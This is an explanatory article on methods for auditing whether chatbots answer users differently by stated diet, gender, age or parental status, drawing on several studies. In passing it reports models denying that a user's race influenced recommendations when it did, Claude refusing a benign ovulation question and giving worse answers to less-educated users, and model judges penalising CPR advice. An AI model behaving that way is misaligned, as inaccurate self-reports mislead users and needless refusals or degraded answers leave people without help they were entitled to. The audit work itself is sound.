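# Testing whether language models answer users differently by stated diet, gender, age or parental status

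## What it means to audit a model's answers to different users

A large language model is a program that responds to text with text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on one. A model's answer can depend on anything in the text it receives, including what that text reveals about the user. Researchers audit this dependence by giving a model the same request repeatedly, changing only what the request reveals about the user, and comparing the answers. A fact about the user is called a *user attribute*. People may mention their diet, gender, age or parental status in passing because the question seems to call for it.

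Suppose two users ask a chatbot for a week of dinners in the same words, but the second user first says "I'm vegan and have two children". The second plan should leave out chicken and cheese, and probably have bigger portions. An auditor compares the two plans for other differences. The second plan might have simpler recipes, cheaper ingredients and nothing spicy, or it might open by praising the user's choices or leave out a cooking technique that the first plan explained. Some of these differences follow from what the user said. Others may come from what the model's training text associates with vegans or parents, and some would have appeared anyway, because a chatbot seldom gives the same answer twice.

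This comparison changes two attributes at once, so if the recipes got simpler, auditors can't tell whether the stated diet or parental status was the cause. They therefore prefer a *counterfactual pair*, which is two prompts that are identical except for one user attribute, such as the dinner request after "I have two children" and the same request after "I have no children".

A question from a user who discloses nothing is still a useful baseline, but it isn't neutral, because the model may assume a default user. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models guess the asker's demographics from a question alone, compared GPT-4.1's answers to neutral, male and female versions of questions that the model had attributed to a man. On a question about investing, the answer to the neutral version resembled the answer to the male one, while the answer to the female version brought in life goals and discipline.

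### How an attribute reaches the model

A prompt is the text to which a model responds. In the simplest case it is just the user's message, but chatbots usually receive more. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rules for its models' behaviour, describes the input as a conversation, a list of messages labelled by source. Some come from the user and some are the model's earlier replies. A *system message* comes from the company that runs the model or, as most researchers use the term more loosely, from the app's developer. Users may not know that it exists. For example, a meal-planning app could copy "The user is 68" from a sign-up form into the system message, and the user would see only the suggested dinners.

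The third route is stored memory, which is information about the user that the service keeps from one chat and can use in the next. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the sources can include past chats, saved memories, files, connected apps such as Gmail, and custom instructions, which are standing notes that users write about themselves. The page gives dietary preferences as an example of a detail that can refine a restaurant search. Stored memory can also include parental status. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and when the user later asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT responds with a jellyfish in a party hat.

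*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT histories donated by 80 people and found that users had not explicitly asked for 96% of them to be saved. The study searched for words such as "remember" and "save", so it could have missed indirect requests, though it would have had to miss a great many to change the overall finding. Two people who type the same dinner request may therefore send the model different text, because their saved memories may be included. Anyone who runs an audit from an ordinary account with memory switched on is also testing the effects of that account's history.

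A *cue* is the text that tells the model a user's attribute. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) sort cues by how openly they reveal the attribute: names and similar surface markers, writing style or dialect, and outright statements such as "I go to church". An example from Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, shows why the attribute and the cue, though easily confused, should be kept separate. They asked Gemma 3, an older open model from Google, a yes-or-no health question and varied both the user's gender and how the model learned it.

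With no cue, the model answered yes. When the user stated a gender in the message, it answered no for women, men and non-binary people alike. When a name signalled the gender, it answered yes only for the male name. When the cue was an earlier conversation by a person of that gender, it answered yes for everyone. An auditor who used names would have reported that the model favours men on this question, while one who used plain statements would have reported no gender difference. This is a single question, chosen to make the point. Across the whole test, the average answers under different cues were strongly correlated, but the differences between groups were much less stable.

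In this kind of audit, a *group* is usually a set of prompts whose cues point to the same value of an attribute, such as all the "vegan" prompts. Often no vegan wrote any of them. Abeliuk and colleagues note that their own name-based test measures how a model treats users it perceives as members of a group, not how it treats actual members. The same caution applies when a 30-year-old researcher adds "I'm 68" before a question.

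### Users, third parties and characters

A chatbot could treat a woman unfairly when she asks it to improve her CV or when an employer asks it to rank her CV against others, but she is the user only in the first case. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of user names, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) call fairness toward the user *first-person fairness* and fairness toward people whom a system ranks or judges *third-person fairness*. Most older research on algorithmic bias concerns third-person fairness in lending, sentencing and hiring.

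Evidence about how a model judges job candidates does not show how it treats its users. Abeliuk and colleagues note that a model could pass every third-person test, never marking down a Black applicant, and still give vaguer career guidance or worse medical advice to users whose cues suggest low status. The two kinds of audit also need different measurements. An auditor can count the decisions in a hiring test, but a dinner plan or a piece of advice has no single right form. Unequal treatment in these answers is a matter of degree, such as a more hedged tone or a shorter list of options, and someone has to decide how to score it.

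The third thing that gets mixed in is role-play. "The user is a vegan mother of two" and "You are a vegan mother of two" differ by a few words, but the second tells the model to play a character. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that both lines of research use the word "persona". A *user persona* is the description of the user that the model receives, not a character for the model to play. Playing a character can have large effects. *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents* (2026) reports that when researchers assigned demographic identities to models carrying out multi-step tasks, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a card game fell by as much as 26.2%, although the identities were irrelevant to the game. This result doesn't directly show how DeepSeek V3 would treat a user with the same identity.

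Models can mistake the user's identity for their own. Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, put user identities into the system message and then asked questions such as "Who am I?" and "Who are you?". When the message read only "I am" followed by the identity, the model took the user's identity for its own in 76.9% of cases. One model, told that the user was a senior citizen, began a maths answer with "Let's see, my dear". When the message began "You are a helpful assistant" and then stated the user's identity, the model stopped making this mistake and still named the user's identity correctly 92.3% of the time. An audit with a carelessly worded cue can therefore measure how a model imitates older users instead of how it treats them.

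### How the four attributes differ

Discrimination law commonly covers gender and age. US federal employment statutes, for example, prohibit discrimination based on sex and, for workers 40 and older, age, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' summary *EEOC Says Discrimination Against Caregivers Can Violate Employment Discrimination Laws* (2022). Parental status is covered less consistently. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) states that the federal statutes do not prohibit discrimination based solely on being a parent or other caregiver. Four states and more than 200 local jurisdictions do prohibit it, according to the Center for WorkLife Law's *Family Caregiver Discrimination* (2022).

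The law usually doesn't protect diet as such, but in 2020 a British employment tribunal held that ethical veganism is a philosophical belief under the Equality Act 2010 (UK Human Rights Blog, *Employment Tribunal provides reasoning in ethical veganism case*, 2020). According to Shipp's account of the case in *Ethical veganism gains protection in the workplace*, an ethical vegan not only eats a vegan diet but opposes all exploitation of animals. A user who types "I'm vegan" could mean either, and a model can't tell which. These are rules for employers, and it would be a stretch to apply them to a model's answers about food, but they show which attributes lawmakers have thought should not decide how people fare.

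Diet and parenthood are also partly chosen, while age is not. A diet can follow from a religion or an illness, so stating it can reveal those too. The bigger difference for an auditor is that diet and parenthood are more often relevant to the request. A vegan who asks for dinner ideas wants a different answer, and so, quite often, does a parent who asks about holidays or working hours. Age and gender matter to some requests too. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026), a test of models that take spoken input, includes health questions whose answers depend on biological sex, but warns that inferring someone's preferences from age or gender can itself be stereotyping. OpenAI deliberately treats users under 18 differently. Its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes software that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, so that extra safeguards apply.

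Diet and parental status, though, often give a model good reason to answer differently, so a difference alone is weak evidence of stereotyping. The same words can both supply useful context and trigger a stereotype in a single reply, and the auditor has to separate the two effects.

Researchers have paid far less attention to diet and parental status than to gender and age. Vijjini and colleagues tested 31 identities across disability, religion, race, gender, politics, age and sexuality, and none of them concerned food or children. Weeber and colleagues chose gender, race and age because earlier work used them so often, which adds more evidence about the attributes already studied most.

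### Counting right and wrong labels

Auditors can't closely read thousands of dinner plans, so they use a *persona classifier* for much of the reading, which is a program, trained model or prompted language model that decides whether a sentence reflects a given user persona. If the persona is "vegan", the classifier should flag "Use oat milk so the sauce stays vegan" but not "Bring a large pan of water to the boil". Flagging "Red lentils cook in twenty minutes" would be a false positive, because that sentence could appear in anybody's plan. A false negative would be missing "Swap the parmesan for toasted breadcrumbs", where the model adapted the recipe to the diet without naming it.

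To see how often this happens, auditors compare the classifier's output with *reference labels*, the labels they treat as correct, which usually come from people. Here are invented counts for 100 sentences from answers to vegan users.

| | Classifier: reflects the persona | Classifier: does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: reflects the persona | 32 (true positives) | 8 (false negatives) | 40 |
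| Reference: does not | 6 (false positives) | 54 (true negatives) | 60 |
| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

*Sensitivity*, also called recall, is the share of truly positive sentences that the classifier labels positive, here 32 of 40, or 80%. It is one of the two measures combined in the F1 score. *Specificity* is the share of truly negative sentences that the classifier labels negative, here 54 of 60, or 90%. The *base rate* is a property of the answers rather than the classifier. It is the share of sentences that are truly positive, here 40 of 100.

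An auditor who had only the classifier's output would report that 38% of the sentences reflect the persona. This is close to the true figure of 40% only because the classifier's errors nearly cancelled. It mislabelled 14 sentences, missing eight that reflect the persona and wrongly including six that don't. The errors may not cancel in the next group, where the base rate may be different and the sentences may be harder to classify.

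### From cue to conclusion

An audit of dinner requests might find that 12% of the sentences a model writes for women reflect the user's stated gender, compared with 5% of those it writes for men. Auditors arrive at this seven-point gap in several steps: they give the model a cue about the user, collect its response, label the sentences, compute a score from the labels, and compare scores between groups. A problem at any step can produce the gap, and the auditors still have to decide what to conclude from it.

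An auditor first has to check that the cues differ only in the trait being tested. If the prompts said "I'm a woman" and "I'm a guy", the second is more casual as well as male, and the model may have responded to the tone. Responses are also random draws, so one answer per prompt is weak evidence. Weeber and colleagues collected three per prompt, for a total of more than ten million. The labels can introduce bias too. If the classifier associates salad with women but not steak with men, it will flag the first and miss the second, and the auditor will attribute the classifier's stereotype to the model.

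The score turns labels into a number for each group. That number may be the share of sentences that reflect the persona, which describes the model's answers to the extent that the labels are correct, or a classifier's accuracy on the group's sentences, which describes the classifier. Both can differ between women and men, and a table headed "results by gender" may report either. The group gap is the difference between two groups' scores, so errors in either score affect it.

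Even with clean cues, enough responses and accurate labels, a seven-point difference would show only that this model mentioned or adjusted to gender more often for women, with this wording and for this kind of request. Finding out whether the women got worse dinners would take a separate measurement. Whether the model wronged them depends on what counts as equal treatment, which no classifier can determine.

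## When a different answer is unequal treatment

Suppose an auditor sends a chatbot the same counterfactual pair many times, and the two sets of answers keep differing. It is tempting to argue like this:

1. The two prompts differ only in the user attribute.
2. The answers differ by more than chance.
3. Therefore the model is biased.

The premises support only the conclusion that stating the attribute changed the answers. Concluding that the model is biased also requires the premise that the attribute should not have changed the answer to this request in this way. Running more prompts can't establish that premise, because it is a claim about how the model should treat the user. Auditors often leave it unstated, and sometimes it is too obvious to need stating, as when a woman gets a worse explanation of compound interest than a man. In other cases the premise is false, or true of only part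 of an answer.

### Testing the missing premise

A vegan who asks for a lasagne recipe should get a different one from what other users get, so that difference isn't unequal treatment. But if the vegan recipe also leaves out how to keep the white sauce from going lumpy, the user's diet doesn't explain the omission.

Suppose a vegan and a meat eater both ask how meat affects health. The facts, such as processed meat raising the risk of bowel cancer, should be the same in both answers. The model can still reasonably mention vitamin B12 to the vegan and portion sizes to the meat eater. Emphasis is harder to judge. A model could write mostly about cancer and heart disease for the vegan and mostly about protein and iron for the meat eater. Even if every sentence were true, the two would come away with opposite impressions. Neither group is clearly worse off, since both probably heard what they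 wanted to hear. Comparing the two answers with each other doesn't show which is distorted, so the auditor has to check each against the medical evidence.

Suppose a mother of two asks what salary to request for a new job. Her children don't change what the work is worth, so the model should suggest the same figure to her as to a father or a childless woman. A lower figure wouldn't answer her question, even if someone defended it as realistic because mothers earn less on average. It would predict what employers tend to pay mothers, and requesting it would help keep the pay gap in place. Her children might still be a reason to mention parental leave or flexible hours.

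Falls are more dangerous at 70 than at 25, so it makes sense to add balance training to an exercise plan for the older user. This relies on a generalisation about 70-year-olds, so generalising doesn't by itself make an answer unfair. Whether it is unfair depends more on how good the evidence for the generalisation is and how much of the answer relies on it. Replacing a strength programme with chair exercises assumes a frailty the user never mentioned, and it could leave a fit 70-year-old weaker.

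Finally, a user might write "I have two children" and ask for dinner ideas, and the reply might begin "Since you're a busy mom". The user didn't mention being busy or being a woman. If the recipes are the same ones everybody gets, only the opening is at issue, and some parents would find it friendly. If every recipe is a 20-minute traybake, the guess has also narrowed the choice of food.

### Four outcomes

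An auditor can sort what happened in these cases into four outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Useful tailoring | The answer changes because the stated fact bears on the request | The vegan's lasagne has no cheese or mince |
| Stereotyped tailoring | The answer changes because of a guess about what people like the user want, can do or have time for | A parent gets only 20-minute recipes without asking for quick ones |
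| Lower quality or accuracy | The answer gets worse by a standard that applies to every user | The vegan's recipe skips a step that the other recipe explains |
| Failure to use a relevant fact | The answer stays the same although the stated fact should have changed it | The vegan gets a recipe with beef |

Counting the differences between paired answers lumps useful tailoring together with stereotyped tailoring and lower quality, and it misses cases where the model should have used a stated fact but didn't. A single reply can also contain several of these outcomes, as when a dinner plan correctly leaves out meat but also assumes that vegans don't like rich food. Stereotyped tailoring doesn't always lower quality, since a dish chosen because of a stereotype may still be excellent, and quality can drop without any stereotype that an auditor could name.

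Useful and stereotyped tailoring are the hardest to tell apart. A change in the answer is probably useful if an auditor can trace it to the user's own words plus a well-supported fact, such as the danger of falls at 70, and probably a stereotype if the only explanation is a guess about the user's tastes or abilities. Careful people applying this test will still disagree about some sentences.

### Why identical answers can be unfair

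A model that ignored everything users said about themselves would pass any test that only checks for differences between answers, even though it would recommend chicken soup to users who said they were vegan.

The same answer can suit some people much better than others. If a chatbot suggests a two-hour evening class to everybody who wants to get fit, a single parent of a toddler has to write back and explain the problem, while other users can just sign up. The uniform answer may also be the one that a particular group already gets. Giving everybody the neutral answer to *DAIQ*'s investing question would more or less mean giving everybody the answer for men, which might be an improvement for women but wouldn't be neutral.

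### An early test with race

Whether users want tailored answers depends partly on how they reveal the attribute. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether models' answers also depend on how users reveal it. They studied race, partly because the US government publishes the racial make-up of universities and neighbourhoods.

In February 2025 the researchers sent about 120,000 requests to seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. In each request, either a final-year high school student asked the model to recommend five universities, or somebody moving to New York, Los Angeles or Chicago asked it to recommend five neighbourhoods. The researchers varied test scores, budgets and similar details independently of race. In the explicit condition, the user ended with a sentence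 such as "Keep in mind that I am Black". In the implicit conditions, the user either mentioned something associated with a racial group, such as a sport or club, or wrote in a dialect, for example "I be in school". The baseline prompts used standard American English and generic details like "I play sports".

The researchers scored each answer by averaging the share of people at each recommended place who belonged to the user's racial group. Suppose a model suggests five universities to a Black student, and their student bodies are 6%, 8%, 9%, 10% and 12% Black. The score is 9%. If the model replaces the university at 10% with a historically Black university at 85%, the score rises to 24%. A single item on the list can therefore change the score a lot.

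These are the scores for GPT-4o's university recommendations.

| How the user revealed their race | White users | Black users | Hispanic users | Asian users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 77.6% | 9.4% | 13.0% | 3.9% |
| Dialect | 78.0% | 9.5% | 14.1% | 3.9% |
| Associated sport, club or similar | 80.3% | 14.0% | 14.5% | 4.3% |
| Explicit statement | 79.7% | 27.6% | 35.1% | 7.9% |

The explicit statement roughly tripled the score for Black users. Mentioning an associated activity raised it by about half, and dialect barely changed it. For neighbourhoods, GPT-4o's score for Black users rose from 12.5% at baseline to 19.7% with an associated activity and 34.1% with an explicit statement. The order was broadly the same for the other models. White users got similar recommendations whatever they revealed, and these were close to the baseline. Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that the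 models' default already suited White users, while other users had to disclose more to get recommendations that suited them equally well.

The large effect of stating race explicitly is weak evidence of stereotyping, because a user who writes "keep in mind" is asking the model to use the fact. A student who asks the model to keep in mind that they are Black may well want to hear about historically Black universities. This wording is also a stronger cue than a plain "I'm Black", just as "Keep in mind that I'm 68" is stronger than "I'm 68".

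The effect of associated activities is more worrying, because these users hadn't asked for anything based on race, and people of any race can play basketball. However, the effect may be smaller in ordinary conversations, because the researchers tested the cues most likely to trigger an association. They asked each model which activities were most "uniquely and stereotypically associated" with each group, then pruned the lists by hand.

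The score also doesn't measure whether a university suits the student. To examine that, the researchers looked at which words the models used unusually often when explaining their recommendations to each group. When dialect was the only difference, "lenient" admissions came up more for Hispanic users and opportunities for part-time "work" more for Black users, although everyone had described similar grades and the same worries about cost. These differences may reflect stereotypes, but the list for Black users also includes "massive", "huge" and "outdoorsy", which fit no obvious stereotype. When users stated their race, the models mentioned "agricultural" programmes more often to Black users. That could reflect a stereotype or just the names of historically Black universities such as Florida Agricultural and Mechanical University.

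Tailoring could be poor even when the user had asked for it. When Black users stated their race, the neighbourhoods that Llama 3.1 70B recommended were home to 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, compared with more than half for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A user who wanted race taken into account could have got a very short list of familiar neighbourhoods from Llama.

The researchers then asked each model in the same conversation, "Did my race influence your recommendations?" When non-White users had stated their race, the models usually answered yes. When these users had only implied it, the models answered yes at most 7.7% of the time. Recommendations could be skewed even when the model answered no. In the conversations where GPT-4o told Black users that their race had no influence, the neighbourhoods it had recommended averaged 15.9% Black residents, against 12.5% at baseline. The difference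 wasn't always this large. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the two figures were 11.18% and 11.17%.

Kantharuban and colleagues say that the models obfuscate the influence of race, which may suggest more intent than the test can show. When a model answers "no" to whether race influenced its recommendations, it generates that answer from the conversation so far, and the answer may not reflect how it produced the recommendations. Either way, users cannot reliably find out whether race played a part by asking the chatbot.

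Weeber and colleagues later found that group differences depend heavily on the cue, which suggests that the implicit and explicit results may not be weaker and stronger versions of the same effect. A study of race also cannot show how large the differences are for gender, age, parental status or diet, which need their own audits.

### What OpenAI's rules say

A rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* covers the "busy mom" remark. Models should "refrain from making personal observations or comments about the user" that the user did not ask for. In one example, a user wearing traditional clothing on video asks for dinner recipes. The good reply asks which cuisines or ingredients the user prefers, while the bad one suggests recipes from the culture the clothes seem to indicate, which OpenAI calls "presumptuous and potentially offensive".

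This is narrower than a ban on making assumptions about users. The April 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, reprinted at length in *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), tells models to make "reasonable assumptions" about people's implicit goals and preferences. In one of its examples, a 41-year-old man with two young daughters, who is interested in AI policy, asks the model to talk him out of voting for a candidate. In the recommended reply, the model declines to tailor its persuasion to him but suggests what might interest him "as a parent with young daughters". So OpenAI accepted a model using a user's stated parental status, at least to choose which information to offer.

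Under a separate fairness rule, models should ignore irrelevant details and, when helping users make decisions, should not discriminate on demographic grounds unless the law or the context requires it. OpenAI's example is a proof of Pythagoras' theorem that gets 5 out of 5 when the student is called Mike and 4.5 when the student is called Maria. If a teacher is asking, this example concerns fairness to someone other than the user. The rule has no matching example of advice to two different users. Neither developers nor users can override the fairness rule, but the rule on personal comments is only a default, so a parenting app could tell its chatbot to greet everyone as a busy parent.

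The sentence about personal comments was the same in April and October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two later revisions of the *Model Spec*, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes they describe mostly concern teenagers and false premises. None of them changes either rule, but both revisions also included small edits that the notes don't list.

Models may not follow the rules written for them. To check, Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each of 46 rules from the *Model Spec*, including the one on personal comments. They collected answers from 16 models and had three models judge whether each answer complied. OpenAI's model judged about 76% of its own answers compliant. This average covers rules on everything from formatting to bomb-making, so we can't tell from it how often models make presumptuous remarks.

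The judging was also unreliable. The judges marked down answers that gave CPR instructions to someone whose friend was unconscious by a pool, because the rule on imminent harm called for generic advice and a disclaimer. When three people labelled 60 of the answers, their agreement was close to chance. The three pairs scored 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Ahmed and colleagues point out that kappa can be low when nearly all answers belong in one category, so the people may have agreed more often than these scores suggest, but their labels are still a weak basis for deciding whether a remark was presumptuous.

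*SpecEval* has a more basic limitation in testing for unequal treatment. It judges each answer by itself, without comparing it to the answer for the same prompt with only the user's stated trait changed. It could catch "since you're a busy mom", but not a salary figure lower than a father would have received.

### Constant answers or tailored ones

One view is that facts and quality must not vary with the user. The best argument for it is that users see only their own answers. A mother who gets a low salary figure has nothing to compare it with, and millions of others could get the same advice without anyone noticing. Kantharuban and colleagues add that it is dangerous for a model to assume from people's race where they would like to live, because redlining for decades denied minority residents of US cities housing and services outside certain areas. OpenAI agrees about facts, and says in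 its April 2025 rules, which Ahmed and colleagues reprint, that the factual content of an answer to an objective question shouldn't depend on how the user phrased it. The rule is meant to stop models from simply agreeing with users, but putting "I'm vegan" before a question also changes its phrasing.

The opposing view is that people who state an attribute usually want the model to use it, as when a vegan mentions their diet before asking for dinner ideas. Ignoring the attribute wastes the user's time. It can also be unfair because, as Kantharuban and colleagues argue, people close to the model's default get a fitting answer without saying anything about themselves. How often people want the model to use what they state is less certain, because the study inferred this from the wording of prompts that the researchers had constructed and didn't ask any users.

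These views conflict less than they seem. A note about vitamin B12 tailors an answer without changing any facts. The disagreement is about which true facts to include and which to put first. Suppose a vegan and her brother compare chats, and she complains that his answer was much more favorable to eating meat. He might reply that the chatbot gave each of them what they cared about. Her complaint wouldn't show how often this happens, but it would be fair if her answer left out a benefit of meat, or his left out a risk, that could change someone's decision. If both answers included those facts and differed only in order and examples, his reply seems good enough.

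It also matters when and why the user stated the attribute. "I'm vegan, what should I cook tonight?" is a request to use the fact. The same words in a saved memory from last year are weaker evidence that the user wants it used, particularly if today's question is about cooking for a friend. Kantharuban and colleagues want models to tell users whenever their identity has affected an answer. A model could say "I've kept these vegan because you told me last year that you're vegan", and the user could then correct it.

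Before collecting any answers, auditors need to write down which parts of an answer the user's stated attribute is allowed to change, because almost any difference is easy to excuse or condemn afterwards. For a parent's dinner request, those parts might include the portion sizes and how spicy the food is, but not how well the recipe explains the cooking.

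## Changing only the stated attribute

Once auditors have decided which parts of an answer an attribute may change, they need pairs of answers in which only the attribute could have caused a difference. This is hard because putting "I'm vegan" before a question also makes the prompt longer and chattier, and because the model's answers would vary even if the prompt stayed the same.

### A small design

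Suppose an auditor testing all four attributes on one model starts by choosing 20 requests. Each attribute should be relevant to some requests and not to others. A stated diet should change the model's plan for a week of dinners, but none of the four attributes should change its explanation of compound interest. If all 20 requests were about food, diet would seem to matter more than it does in ordinary use.

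The auditor then writes a short cue to put before the unchanged request. "I'm vegan" needs a counterpart of similar length and tone, such as "I eat meat". The counterpart often sounds awkward, because people seldom mention a trait that others take for granted. *FAIRPAIR* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) gives the example of disability, since people without one might never say so. "I have no children" is an odd way to start a question about compound interest, and the model could infer something from it. Writing three versions of each cue at least keeps the result from depending on a single sentence.

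The design also needs a control request with no cue and a pair of control requests that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as "My front door is blue" and "My front door is green". If the explanation of compound interest gets shorter after "I'm 68" and just as short after "My front door is blue", the user's age isn't the reason. The difference between the blue-door and green-door answers also shows how big a gap this method produces when the stated fact shouldn't matter.

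| What the cue states | Values | Wordings | Prompts per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | vegan, meat eater | 3 | 6 |
| Gender | woman, man, non-binary | 3 | 9 |
| Age | 28, 68 | 3 | 6 |
| Parental status | two children, none | 3 | 6 |
| Irrelevant fact | blue door, green door | 3 | 6 |
| Nothing | none | 1 | 1 |

That makes 34 prompts per request and 680 in total. The auditor sends each prompt with a cue ten times, always in a new conversation with memory off. The prompt without a cue has only one wording, so the auditor sends it 30 times to give the baseline as many responses as each value of an attribute. The total is 360 responses per request, or 7,200 for the whole design. If each response has 30 sentences, there are 216,000 sentences to label for a single model.

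The auditor compares answers within each request. Suppose dinner plans average 600 words for meat eaters and 580 for vegans, while explanations of compound interest average 250 and 230. The 20-word gap is small next to the 350-word difference between the two kinds of request, so the auditor could easily miss it by pooling all the answers. Instead, the auditor averages the responses for each diet within each request, subtracts one average from the other, and then averages these differences across requests. The auditor averages before subtracting because individual responses have no natural partners (the vegan's fourth dinner plan has nothing to do with the meat eater's fourth). Collecting more responses makes the result more precise for these 20 requests, but the auditor needs more requests to learn much about others.

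### How much answers differ anyway

To tell whether the vegan's answers and the meat eater's differ by more than chance, the auditor can compare the difference with the variation among answers to one unchanged prompt, as Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues proposed in 2024. Their prompts describe a third person instead of the user, as in "John is a man working as a counselor", and they tested models that are now very old, but the calculation works just as well for prompts that describe the user.

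They had each model write many continuations of the sentence about John and of a matching sentence about Jane. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the John texts to be about Jane, so that every text in the comparison was about the same person. Otherwise, the mention of a group could itself change a text's score. In one of their examples, changing "white man" to "black man" in an otherwise identical sentence made a standard toxicity classifier rate it as 14% more likely to be toxic.

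The method uses three averages:

- B is the average difference between a text that started with John and one that started with Jane.
- V(John) is the average difference between two texts that both started with John.
- V(Jane) is the average difference between two texts that both started with Jane.

The score is B² / (V(John) × V(Jane)). A score of 1 means that changing the name altered the text no more than rerunning the same prompt would have.

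One measure of difference was the share of words that two texts don't have in common. For InstructGPT, an ancestor of ChatGPT, two John texts differed by 78.7% on average, two Jane texts by 81.3%, and a John text and a Jane text by 81.4%. The score is 81.4² / (78.7 × 81.3), or 1.04. An auditor who compared only one John text with one Jane text would have seen about four-fifths of the words change and could easily have blamed gender, although two texts with the same name differed almost as much.

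Across six models and two measures, the average scores ranged from 1.00 to 1.09. Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues report that the differences were statistically significant for every model except GPT-2, including some whose scores round to 1.00. With enough samples, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

A score near 1 doesn't rule out stereotypes either, because word overlap is a coarse measure. When the researchers compared phrase frequencies, texts that started with John had more about finance, technology and competence at work, while those that started with Jane had more about family, hobbies and being kind. In the small design, ten vegan and ten meat-eater answers to one request give 100 comparisons across the groups and 45 within each. That is enough to estimate the yardstick, but the auditor still has to measure something more specific than shared words.

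### Cues that state more than one fact

"Mum of three" reveals both the user's gender and their parental status. Separating the effects of the two requires four cues: a woman with three children, a man with three children, a woman with none and a man with none. If only the mother gets quick recipes, the cause is the combination of gender and parental status, which testing each attribute separately could have missed.

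Crossing all four attributes gives 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, while the small design tests nine values one at a time. Each prompt would also have to begin with four facts about the user, which hardly anybody would write. Some attributes can't be separated from the traits they suggest. "I'm 68" suggests retirement and perhaps grandchildren, and adding "and I work full time" removes the suggestion of retirement only by making the user less typical.

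Using real people as personas makes the problem worse, because each name also brings in everything else known about that person. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to pick 50 famous people who differ along 11 lines, including diet and politics, and acknowledges that this biased the sample. Two of the people used to check the politics and diet labels, Halle Berry and Ellen DeGeneres, are both American women who work in entertainment, and the paper notes that DeGeneres stopped being vegan after 2020. If a model answered such a group differently from a group of politicians, diet would be only one of many possible reasons.

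Invented biographies can have the same flaw. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B give worse information to people with less education, weaker English or a foreign background. They put a short first-person biography before multiple-choice questions and counted correct answers. They chose biographies partly because ChatGPT's memory similarly gives the model facts about the user. The questions have right answers, so a lower score can't be explained as tailoring.

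The biographies differ in far more than education, though. Poole-Dayan and colleagues print several in the longer 2024 version of their paper. The educated native speaker is Dr Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston who plays the violin. The less educated one is Jimmy from small-town Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes hunting and fixing old cars. If Jimmy gets worse answers, the reason could be his schooling, dialect, home state or hobbies. The researchers acknowledge that biographies written by a language model tend towards caricature, which may exaggerate the results.

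They therefore ran a follow-up that changed only education and country and kept the hobbies and other details the same. This table shows the percentage of school-level science questions each model got right.

| Biography before the question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
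| Iranian, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 hardly changed. Claude lost about two points when the American user was less educated and about 25 points when the Iranian user was less educated, so testing education only on Americans would have missed most of the effect. Some of Claude's losses across the experiments were refusals. In one refusal, a user from a Russian village asked on which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs, and Claude replied that this was unrelated to fishing, old cars and folk music.

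Education can't be the main cause of Llama's losses, because it lost 21 points for the more educated American and only 14 for the less educated one. More likely, almost any biography before the question lowered its score. The only control was a question with no biography. A neutral biography would have tested this directly.

### Six cues for the same attribute

The small design puts each attribute in the user's own message. Weeber and colleagues, whose health question got different answers under different cues, compared six ways of conveying gender, age and race. Four put a name or a plain statement in either the user's message or the system message. The other two put an earlier conversation before the question, either one involving real people or one in which language models wrote both sides. None of these conversations mentioned the attribute outright.

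Their 1,666 questions covered four tasks:

- **Advice:** whether to see a doctor, what the law allows, whether the user qualifies for benefits, what salary to request, and political questions.
- **Medical claims:** judging whether they are true.
- **Reddit posts:** judging who was at fault in posts from the forum "Am I the Asshole".
- **Political writing:** writing texts on political issues, which another model scored for their stance.

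Every task except the writing called for a one-word or one-number answer. The researchers used ten user personas, five versions of each cue and three responses per prompt. With the baseline, that makes 1,666 × (6 × 10 × 5 + 1) × 3, or about 1.5 million responses from each of seven models. The models were two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, plus GPT-4o mini. All are well behind today's best models.

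On average, the correlation between the results for any two cues was between 0.91 and 0.96, where 1 would mean that both cues put all the results in the same order. It was above 0.98 for salaries and as low as 0.73 for medical claims. These correlations could be high even if the cues showed different gaps between groups. A software engineer gets a higher suggested salary than a cashier under every cue, which by itself pushes the correlation towards 1. If one cue also lowered every woman's suggested salary by $3,000, the order of the jobs would barely change.

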